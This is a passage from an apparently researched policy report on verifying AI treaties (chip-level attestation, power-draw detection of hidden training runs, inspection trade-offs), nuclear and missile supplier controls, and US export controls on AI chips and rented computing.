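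Inspectors could verify the record by repeating parts of the declared work. Ansari describes a design in which the chips save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, along with a digital fingerprint of each copy. Inspectors choose a stretch of the training at random, repeat it from the earlier copy with the declared data, and check that they arrive at the later one. This would be good evidence that the declared run took place, but inspectors would need the developer's code, data and weights, which are its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

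Another option is to make forbidden training impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must regularly exchange huge files, 200 gigabytes at a time for the imaginary 100-billion-weight model, while a model's answers are only a few bytes per token. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside it. They think this would need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

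Ansari is more doubtful, because developers are learning to train with much less communication. In the INTELLECT-1 project, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Under a limit of one gigabyte a second, which has come up in American policy discussions, each 200-gigabyte exchange would take 200 seconds, or about 9 percent of that interval. A limit would have to be far stricter to stop such a run. But projects of this kind had trained models of only up to 10 billion weights, and nobody knows whether the method can match the largest data centres.

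### Detecting training from power use

Inspectors might also be able to tell what a chip is doing from the electricity it draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current sensor on one Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100, and recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Software trained on these traces could tell training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. The weight update at the end of each step made training especially easy to recognise.

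An operator would have a reason to disguise forbidden training, so Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises. They tested each one against a detector fitted to the other three, and for three of the four disguises it caught training at least 99 percent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chip's own readings instead of an outside sensor. Their detector was 98 percent accurate across nine types of chip, but one disguise cut its detection rate to 43 percent. The chip's owner might also falsify the readings.

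Both detectors learned from examples of cheating, so a disguise their designers had not thought of could defeat them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor only on permitted work, so that it would raise an alarm at anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes in which the chip switched between declared work and hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

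This is an impressive result for one chip, but at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The real rate could be much lower, since this estimate rests on a single alarm. Software could also look for alarms that many chips raise together. Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, however, and training spread over thousands of chips may look quite different.

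The method also depends on complete and uncorrupted recordings of the permitted work. With one kind of incomplete recording, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms, so inspectors would have had no warning that it had stopped working. They could guard against this by occasionally running some training to check that the monitor detects it. That test would have exposed the incomplete recording, but Kimpson found that it does not expose every kind of corrupted recording.

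### Chips that report on themselves

Inspectors would need less access if chips could produce trustworthy records of their own use. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the technology. It can run a program in a protected area that even the chip's owner cannot look into, and can issue a signed statement of what software it is running. Nvidia built this for cloud customers who want to keep their data hidden from their provider. Ansari reports that the H100's version does not cover work spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

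A more ambitious proposal, FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could count operations, record which data the chip used and erase its secret keys if someone broke the seal. Nobody has a version that would be secure enough for a treaty.

The inspected state would have the chips in its own buildings, perhaps near a first-class laboratory that could tamper with them. Ansari argues that the chips need not be tamper-proof, because a laboratory can attack a few of them but not many thousands. It would be enough if tampering left marks that inspectors could find later, like a broken IAEA seal. A flaw planted at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each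 supply a security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed.

Estimates differ on how long this would take. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such chips and another four years for them to become common. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would therefore become common between 2032 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years and could be added to existing chips.

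In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then. Their conclusions do not depend on favourable conditions, because they assume that developers can spread training across many sites and that algorithms improve quickly.

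Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the near term, although they too say that most of the methods need years of research. They think physical access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who can walk through the building, install cameras and read the code does not need a perfect sensor. But such an inspector also learns a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement.

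### Who has inspected whom

Great powers have accepted intrusive inspections when they were mutual. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This complicates Emery-Xu and colleagues' point that intrusive inspections have mostly applied to regional powers.

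In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for patterns in a database of arms control agreements at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, and an international institution supplied the inspectors 4.9 percent of the time. In treaties with more members, an institution supplied them 47.4 percent of the time. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as permanently installed cameras, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. All ten clauses that forbid interference with a rival's satellites and other monitoring equipment were in two-party treaties.

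Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring and visit sites when something looked wrong. They also want unusual computing activity to trigger a challenge inspection automatically. This is sensible given the history of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no government has been willing to make the accusation that a challenge inspection requires. Automatic triggers would work only if false alarms were rare. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn about staffing, since nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior AI engineer may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

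However, the analysis came out of a two-day research event, and its data are weak support for a design. The percentages are consistent with 3 of 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties and 18 of 38 in the others, so reclassifying a few cases would change them noticeably. Mechanisms in the same treaty are not independent of each other, and many of the two-party treaties were between Washington and Moscow. The database also leaves out failed negotiations, including those that failed over inspections, and it records what treaties provided for, which may differ from what worked.

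*Trust but Quantify*, a companion analysis by Wan, Miars and colleagues, examines whether more dangerous weapons get stricter verification. It scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how many checks they had and how much inspectors could see. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while START I, which cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, had the highest score, 59. Wan and colleagues think political symmetry explains the strongest verification systems better than danger does, because each superpower wanted to inspect the other and could insist on it.

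Wan and colleagues gave their fourth-highest score, 49, to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal was asymmetrical, since Iran accepted inspections that the other parties did not. A partial regime for AI would resemble that deal more than START if it put most of the burden on states without the technology. The scores also depend on the researchers' own choice of weights.

### Three inspections or seven

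In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

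Neither number came from a calculation. Suppose there are 20 suspicious tremors in a year and one is a secret test. Three random inspections have a 15 percent chance of finding it, and seven have a 35 percent chance. If spies and better instruments narrow the list to seven tremors, the chances rise to 43 percent and 100 percent. Science can help estimate the length of the list, but it cannot determine how large a chance of missing a test a government should accept.

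Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher, who argues in her history of nuclear verification that whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgment. One dispute was about cheating by setting off a nuclear test in a large underground cavity, which does muffle the explosion. Opponents of a ban assumed that a cheat could do this easily and that any such possibility was unacceptable, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Governments would have similar arguments about AI when deciding how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability.

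Inspections also reveal secrets, which is why Khrushchev wanted few of them. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that this helps explain why arms control is so rare. In Daley's summary of their argument, a state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also show it where to strike in a war.

Suppose inspectors' access is measured on a scale from 0, where they see nothing, to 100, where they see everything. If the inspecting state needs at least 40 to be confident and the inspected state can tolerate at most 50, any level from 40 to 50 will work. But if the inspected state can tolerate at most 30, no level is acceptable to both, even if both governments sincerely want to keep the agreement.

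Inspections of AI data centres are likely to reveal a lot of sensitive information, because the same chips may serve businesses, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed under a threshold might also learn how quickly the country could assemble more computing power, which sites are used for military work and how its best laboratory trains models.

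### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that better technology could aggravate the problem, even if it lets inspectors learn more while seeing less, because the difficulties of detection, secrecy and politics make one another worse.

He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Neither has to stop training, so the agreement provides only warning. Fear of spying leads each government to restrict what inspectors see, which leaves doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which require more access and revive the fear of spying. AI speeds up this cycle, because software that can find a hidden training run in a mass of data can also find secrets in it. A government also has to consider what a rival with much better software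 might extract from the same records in ten years.

Suppose better analysis software reduces the access inspectors need from 40 to 25 on the scale above. That makes agreement easier if the inspected state still tolerates 50. But if the software also makes every record more revealing, the state may tolerate only 20, which would make agreement impossible.

Whether this would happen depends on which of the two numbers falls faster, and Daley offers no evidence on that. The Cold War record gives some reason for hope. Governments that could not agree in 1963 on whether to allow three inspections or seven had inspectors living outside each other's factories 25 years later. Their relations had improved greatly by then, which suggests politics can reverse the cycle as well as drive it. Daley says his argument applies only where both sides want an agreement. A government that expects a decisive lead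 in AI would not want one.

### Limiting what inspectors learn

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors can confirm compliance without seeing everything. In a nuclear precedent, inspectors under the INF Treaty used a detector that told types of missile apart by the neutrons they gave off and revealed little else about them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this case and stresses that the experts could check such measurements against objective standards.

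Harack and colleagues propose simple, single-purpose verification devices in each AI data centre and a jointly checked facility that analyses the results. The facility would report whether a rule had been broken without revealing the underlying data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record everything passing in and out of a cluster for later checking, without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust.

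Software can also examine the secrets and pass on only its conclusions. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor examines private material and answers the inspectors' questions with "true" or "false". A limit on the number of questions keeps the leak to about 80 bits (ten bytes) per session, far too little to steal a 200-gigabyte model.

But even a few bits can reveal something important. Seventeen well-chosen yes-or-no answers can determine the exact number of chips in a data centre that has up to 131,072. A limit on the quantity of information protects weights and code well because they are large, but it is much less effective for short facts, such as where the military work takes place. The parties would therefore also have to agree on which questions inspectors may ask. In one version, the company that runs the auditor's AI model also sees some of the data, and a rival government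 might not accept that company as neutral.

Tests of how much these methods leak are at an early stage. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that this does not show a whole inspection system would be safe against a hostile state. Kimpson's experiment measured how well a power sensor detects training, but not what else a rival could learn from months of such recordings. They would show at least when each chip was busy.

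Daley would require that inspected states be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and that independent teams test how much a rival could infer by combining many reports. He admits that some leakage is unavoidable, since no agreement can control what intelligence agencies work out from other sources.

Daley also recommends that governments test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing methods that later went into the verification system of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI changes too quickly for that pace, so he suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially. Kimpson has published the recordings from the power experiment, so engineers in rival countries could already use them to look for weaknesses in the monitor and see what else the recordings reveal.

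## Supplier controls on nuclear and missile technology

Supplier controls apply when a state tries to buy equipment, whereas inspections cover equipment it already has. The governments of producing countries refuse the sale or attach conditions to it.

An exporting government may want to deny a buyer the technology for good, only delay the buyer by forcing it to find another seller or make the item itself, or sell on the condition that the buyer lets inspectors in. Whether the controls count as a success can depend on which of these it wanted. If a state gets the bomb eight years later than it would have without the controls, they failed to deny it the bomb, but they may have delayed it as long as anyone could have expected.

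### How a supplier group works

Suppose a German company wants to sell a factory abroad a flow-forming machine, which presses metal into thin, seamless tubes. The machine can make car parts and the rotors of gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium.

German officials start by checking a shared list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member governments, keeps two such lists. Its Trigger List covers goods especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and exporting any of them triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country. Its Dual-Use List uses narrow technical specifications to identify industrial goods that could also help someone make a bomb. For example, it includes flow-forming machines that have at least three rollers and can be fitted with computer control.

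Germany then decides on its own, under German law. The group has no secretariat and takes no collective decisions on licences, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) explains. For goods on the Trigger List, the buyer's government must also give formal assurances about their use and promise not to pass on the most sensitive ones without the seller's consent.

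If Germany refuses to license a dual-use item, it notifies the other members, who can then refuse the same buyer. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy, although a member that wants to make the sale may still do so after consulting Germany.

In 2004 the group adopted a catch-all rule for goods on neither list. If officials learn that an ordinary pump may be going to a nuclear weapons programme, they can require a licence for it.

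Notices of refusal matter because there is little point in refusing if somebody else will sell. Suppose a sale is worth 5 to the exporting country, and the buyer's success would cost that country 20. If *q* is the chance that the buyer finds another seller, a refusal prevents an expected loss of 20(1 − *q*), so it pays only if

20(1 − *q*) > 5, that is, if *q* < 3/4.

With two other possible sellers, each 20 percent likely to sell, the chance *q* that at least one of them sells is 36 percent, and the exporter should refuse. With ten, *q* is 89 percent, and the exporter might as well sell. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) cites studies that found this kind of "race to the bottom" among competing nuclear suppliers.

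### From India's test to the Dual-Use List

The NPT obliged exporters to require safeguards on nuclear equipment but did not list the equipment. The Zangger Committee, a group of NPT members, began working out a list in 1971, and the first trigger list appeared in 1974.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, met in London in 1975 to tighten their export rules. They also included France, a major supplier that was not in the Zangger Committee and did not join the NPT until 1992. The group published guidelines in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991.

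Iraq got around a list of finished nuclear goods by buying industrial equipment that was not on the list and using it to make items that were. The members responded at a 1992 meeting in Warsaw with a dual-use list of about 65 items, which took effect on 1 January 1993, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*.

In Warsaw they also made full-scope safeguards a condition of new supply. Under the group's earlier rules, a country could buy a reactor if it accepted inspectors there, even if it kept them out of another reactor. The new rule required any state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all its current and future nuclear activities before it could buy anything on the Trigger List.

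The rules for enrichment and reprocessing plants come closer to denial of supply. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, the buyer must at least belong to the NPT. Members should also show restraint if more than one of them has an active notice of refusal against an organisation on the buyer's territory.

The group says that its members have refused exports to few NPT parties, and that almost all their refusals have concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. Outsiders cannot easily check this because members share their refusal notices in confidence.

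### The missile regime's numerical line

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven Western governments set up in 1987, relies on a numerical threshold. Its members should almost never export a complete rocket, cruise missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and should never export a factory to make one. A simple early nuclear warhead would weigh roughly 500 kg, and 300 km is about the minimum range a missile needs to matter strategically in a compact region. Members have more discretion over smaller missiles and most components.

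Officials have to consider payload and range together, because a missile can fly farther with a lighter payload. One that carries 800 kg for 250 km might well carry 500 kg beyond 300 km.

Manufacturers design missiles to fall just under the regime's limits. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. The makers of BrahMos, an Indian-Russian cruise missile, gave its range as 290 km until India joined the regime in 2016, and then extended the range.

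The threshold also proved hard to update. The regime's founders wrote it for missiles, but it also covered large surveillance drones, and changing it required every member's agreement. In 2020 the United States decided, without waiting any longer for agreement, to treat drones slower than 800 km/h less strictly.

A more basic complaint from states outside the regime is that the haves use it against the have-nots. *Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of delivery* (2022) calls this perception the regime's "birth defect".

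### Condor

The Missile Technology Control Regime's best-known success was stopping the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina developed in the 1980s with Egypt and Iraq, using technology from German and Italian companies. Its designers wanted it to carry a 500 kg warhead about 1,000 km. After 1987 the regime's members made parts and expertise harder to get, and in 1988 American authorities broke up an attempt to smuggle materials for the missile to Egypt. Egypt withdrew from the project, and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, ended it in the early 1990s. Argentina joined the regime in 1993.

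Controls could work because the three partners depended on foreign companies for parts they could not make. But Argentina was also in a severe economic crisis, and Menem wanted better relations with Washington, which was pressing him to scrap the missile, so it is hard to say whether the controls would have been enough on their own. Iraq also found a substitute by modifying Soviet Scud missiles to fly about twice as far, and it fired them at Tehran in 1988.

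Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, identified Russia, China and North Korea as the most significant secondary suppliers of weapons technology. He concluded that traditional controls sometimes slowed a programme or raised its cost but left these countries' trade largely unaffected. Russia had belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime since 1995, so bringing a supplier into a regime did not necessarily stop its sales.

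### Does nuclear assistance lead to nuclear weapons?

If withholding nuclear technology prevents proliferation, states that receive it should be more likely to build nuclear weapons. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) tested this with data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help designing a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material. Twelve countries received at least one of these forms of assistance.

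Israel shows how much such help can achieve. In 1958 it had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, supplied a weapon design and trained its scientists. By 1967 Israel had assembled its first bomb. China later gave Pakistan enrichment technology, and Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was running, which spared the Pakistanis a lot of trial and error.

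Kroenig estimated that sensitive assistance multiplied a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by about eight, after controlling for factors such as wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, the figure was about four. Both estimates are imprecise, as his standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 2 to 28 for all countries and 1.1 to 17 for those with programmes.

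Kroenig checked that the result did not depend on China, Israel or Pakistan alone, and it got stronger when he compared recipients with similar non-recipients. Still, six of the nine countries that acquired the bomb in this period had no sensitive assistance, and industrial capacity made a much bigger difference, about thirty-fold. He also cites Egypt as a country that failed because it could not get substantial help, which is puzzling because his own list of recipients includes Egypt, for French reprocessing aid from 1980.

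Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler (2010) made the most direct criticism in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*. They re-ran the analysis with a broader measure of national capability, the composite index commonly used in research on war, and found that assistance had little effect. Strong states may be better at both attracting help and building bombs.

Kroenig's related work found that governments tend to give sensitive nuclear help to states that share an enemy with them. A common enemy also gives the recipient a reason to want the bomb, so some recipients might have built one without the help. Export licensing is no obstacle when a government wants a friendly state to have the technology, as France did with Israel, because the same government issues the licences.

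In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. He found that even peaceful help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, made countries more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. If he is right, controlling only the most sensitive equipment is not enough, and the NPT's promise to share peaceful technology works against its main purpose.

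Miller, by contrast, found that countries generating nuclear electricity or building reactors to do so were not significantly more likely than others to pursue the bomb or, if they had a weapons programme, to complete it. He accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build. But it also usually comes with safeguards, gives other governments more to threaten with sanctions, and involves regular purchases from foreign companies, which give intelligence agencies opportunities to gather information.

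Fuhrmann's and Miller's findings may be compatible, because many cooperation agreements never lead to a power station. So few countries have built bombs that a real difference could also fail to reach statistical significance. Even so, the studies together give more support to withholding enrichment and reprocessing plants than to refusing ordinary reactors, which suppliers can use to get inspectors into the country.

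### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. He went home in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan then bought much of what it needed from Western companies, often as individual parts that the control lists did not cover.

Pakistan later became a supplier itself. Between 1987 and 2002, by Kroenig's dates, it distributed sensitive technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea with Khan's help. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes the same route, from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to those three countries.

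The network offered Libya a nearly complete enrichment plant and a bomb design. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and companies in Dubai handled shipments. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the members' lists and notices of refusal did not bind the officials who could have stopped the trade there. American and British intelligence eventually penetrated the network, and in October 2003 the authorities intercepted the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

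For about fifteen years, the controls had failed to deny access to nuclear and missile technology. In April 2004 the UN Security Council tried to close the gap with Resolution 1540, which requires every state, including those outside the supplier groups, to control exports of such technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its catch-all rule the following month.

### Can a determined state do without suppliers?

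Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks closing such gaps would not be enough. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. The design has been public for decades. Gernot Zippe developed it while working in the Soviet Union, left in 1956 and later patented it in the West (Nuclear Engineering International, *Tracking the technology*).

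Kemp studied the history of about 20 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Jenkins reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that Kemp found 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp counted 14 countries that got centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp concludes that technology was a real barrier early on but was no longer one by the end of the 1980s.

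Most of these countries, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp therefore wants governments to focus more on weakening states' motives for seeking nuclear weapons, by reducing the threats they face and making the bomb less prestigious.

The first reply to Kemp is that controls cause delay, and he accepts part of it. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, notes that Kemp thinks controls can keep a state from building high-performance machines and can force it to spend time solving problems that an experienced supplier would have solved for it.

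Centrifuge performance matters because turning natural uranium into one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A simple early centrifuge does about one unit a year, while a good modern one does five or more.

5,000 / 1 = 5,000 simple machines for one significant quantity a year

5,000 / 5 = 1,000 modern machines for the same amount

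A state limited to 1,000 simple machines would need five years. That would give other governments time to find out and respond, although a patient state could build more machines.

Defenders of controls also argue that they help detect weapons programmes, because a state that buys abroad leaves evidence. King's College London researchers explain that under the Additional Protocol governments tell the IAEA about their nuclear exports, so the agency can check whether the buyer has declared the import. Attempts to buy goods that are not on the control lists can also expose a programme if a suspicious company alerts its government.

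But this works only against a state that buys from foreign suppliers. A government with enough engineers can make its own centrifuges, and strict export controls give it a reason to do so. Domestic production would probably take longer but leave fewer traces. Kemp considers a secret centrifuge plant enormously difficult to detect.

Controls should therefore work best against states that want the bomb but struggle to run a long industrial project. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been limited by their own institutions, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Libya received centrifuges and a weapon design from the Khan network but never got an enrichment plant working.

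### The exemption for India

India kept inspectors out of its military plants, so the rule on full-scope safeguards largely shut it out of the nuclear market. In 2005 the United States agreed to seek an exception. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters had founded in response to India's nuclear test, decided by consensus that members could sell to Indian civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards.

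In return, India separated its civilian plants from its military ones, accepted inspections of the civilian ones, promised to sign an additional protocol and continued its moratorium on nuclear tests. Supporters could fairly argue that India had not accepted full-scope safeguards even after suppliers had insisted on them for sixteen years, and that the deal at least let inspectors into more of its reactors.

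Critics worried that imported uranium would free India's own uranium for weapons. A tonne of natural uranium can yield roughly 0.9 kg of weapons-grade plutonium. If imports freed 90 tonnes a year, that would be enough for about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. India's reactor capacity may limit plutonium production more than its uranium supply does.

The exemption's damage to the rule is harder to measure. Other countries had given up nuclear weapons and opened all their nuclear plants to inspection, and now India had access to much of the same trade while keeping its bombs. Pakistan asked for similar treatment. China kept selling Pakistan reactors, arguing that they were covered by an agreement made before China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. No new state has built a bomb since 2008, so the exemption did not set off a wave of proliferation. But a government that wants to wait out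 a supply condition can now point to India, which did so with the backing of a powerful country.

### Wassenaar after the members fell out

The consensus rule made the Indian exemption hard to obtain, and it also lets one member block changes that all the others want. The Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, founded in 1996, has 42 members, including Russia. Its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, was a Western group set up to keep technology from the Soviet bloc.

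After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many Wassenaar members imposed broad export controls on Russia, but they still needed its consent to add anything to the shared list. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has unilaterally blocked attempts to update the list.

The existing list stays in force in the meantime, and each government can add its own controls. The United States, Britain, Japan and several others have adopted similar national rules on quantum computers and other new technologies. This can work well if the governments that agree also make the goods. But a member that has not adopted the new rules can keep selling them, and Wassenaar's procedures for reporting refusals cover only goods on the shared list.

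The Nuclear Suppliers Group could run into the same trouble, because it also works by consensus and includes both Russia and China. It still meets every year, although its own history of the 2022 to 2025 meetings mentions mostly reviews of guidance documents. A stalemate there would do less harm at first, because the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have "remained static", as Kemp puts it, and an old list still covers most of them. A list of advanced electronics, by contrast, can miss important new products within a few years.

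## Export controls on AI chips and rented computing

No supplier group exists for AI chips. Since 2022 the United States has instead used its own export law to keep the best ones out of China. It can do this because a few companies, nearly all in the United States or friendly countries, dominate the hardest stages of production.

### Where the supply chain is narrow

| Stage | Main companies | Governments that can act |
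|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other production equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so Chinese factories print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines. This is slower and spoils more chips. High-bandwidth memory is placed beside the processor and feeds it data, and without enough of this memory, a fast processor sits idle much of the time.

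Under the "foreign direct product rule", US export controls also apply to listed chips made abroad if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced factory does. Enforcement is easier when the local government has a similar rule, so in December 2024 the United States exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted matching controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. It also placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory that month (Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*).

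### Chips designed to fit the limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the original controls on 7 October 2022. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, they covered all of China because its policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the armed forces access to the best commercial AI, and Washington did not think it could deny chips to the military while selling them to other Chinese buyers.

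The 2022 limit applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but computed about as fast as the A100 and H100. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that BIS put too much weight on link speed and underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

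A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 does roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which combined a TPP of about 2,400 with fast memory and so was much better at running models than at training them.

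Missile makers had likewise designed rockets to stay just under the Missile Technology Control Regime's limits. BIS, however, could change its threshold after a year without the consent of 34 other governments.

### From worldwide licensing to renewed sales

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to most of the world, with exceptions for 18 allies and for small orders. Other countries could have obtained large clusters if they accepted security conditions, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule was meant to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

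The AI Diffusion Rule came closer than any other American chip rule to a partial regime in the NPT's sense, because it sorted countries into tiers and set terms for those outside the top one. But the United States drew up the tiers alone, and several partners disliked their placement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which BIS called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

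US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20, which stopped its sale. By August it was willing to grant them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The chips would pass through the United States for laboratory tests and incur a 25 percent tariff, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

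### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as the controls on China tightened. Some of the new data centres in these countries served Chinese customers. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips overseas (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*).

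BIS had long advised that renting out computing power is not an export, since the company sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In May 2026 BIS clarified that Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence to buy controlled AI chips even for sites outside China (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). That guidance still did not rule out data centres with non-Chinese owners and Chinese tenants.

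Congress had been trying to close the same gap. On 12 January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over access through the cloud (Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026)). The bill still needed to pass the Senate when BIS acted.

### The rule of November 2026

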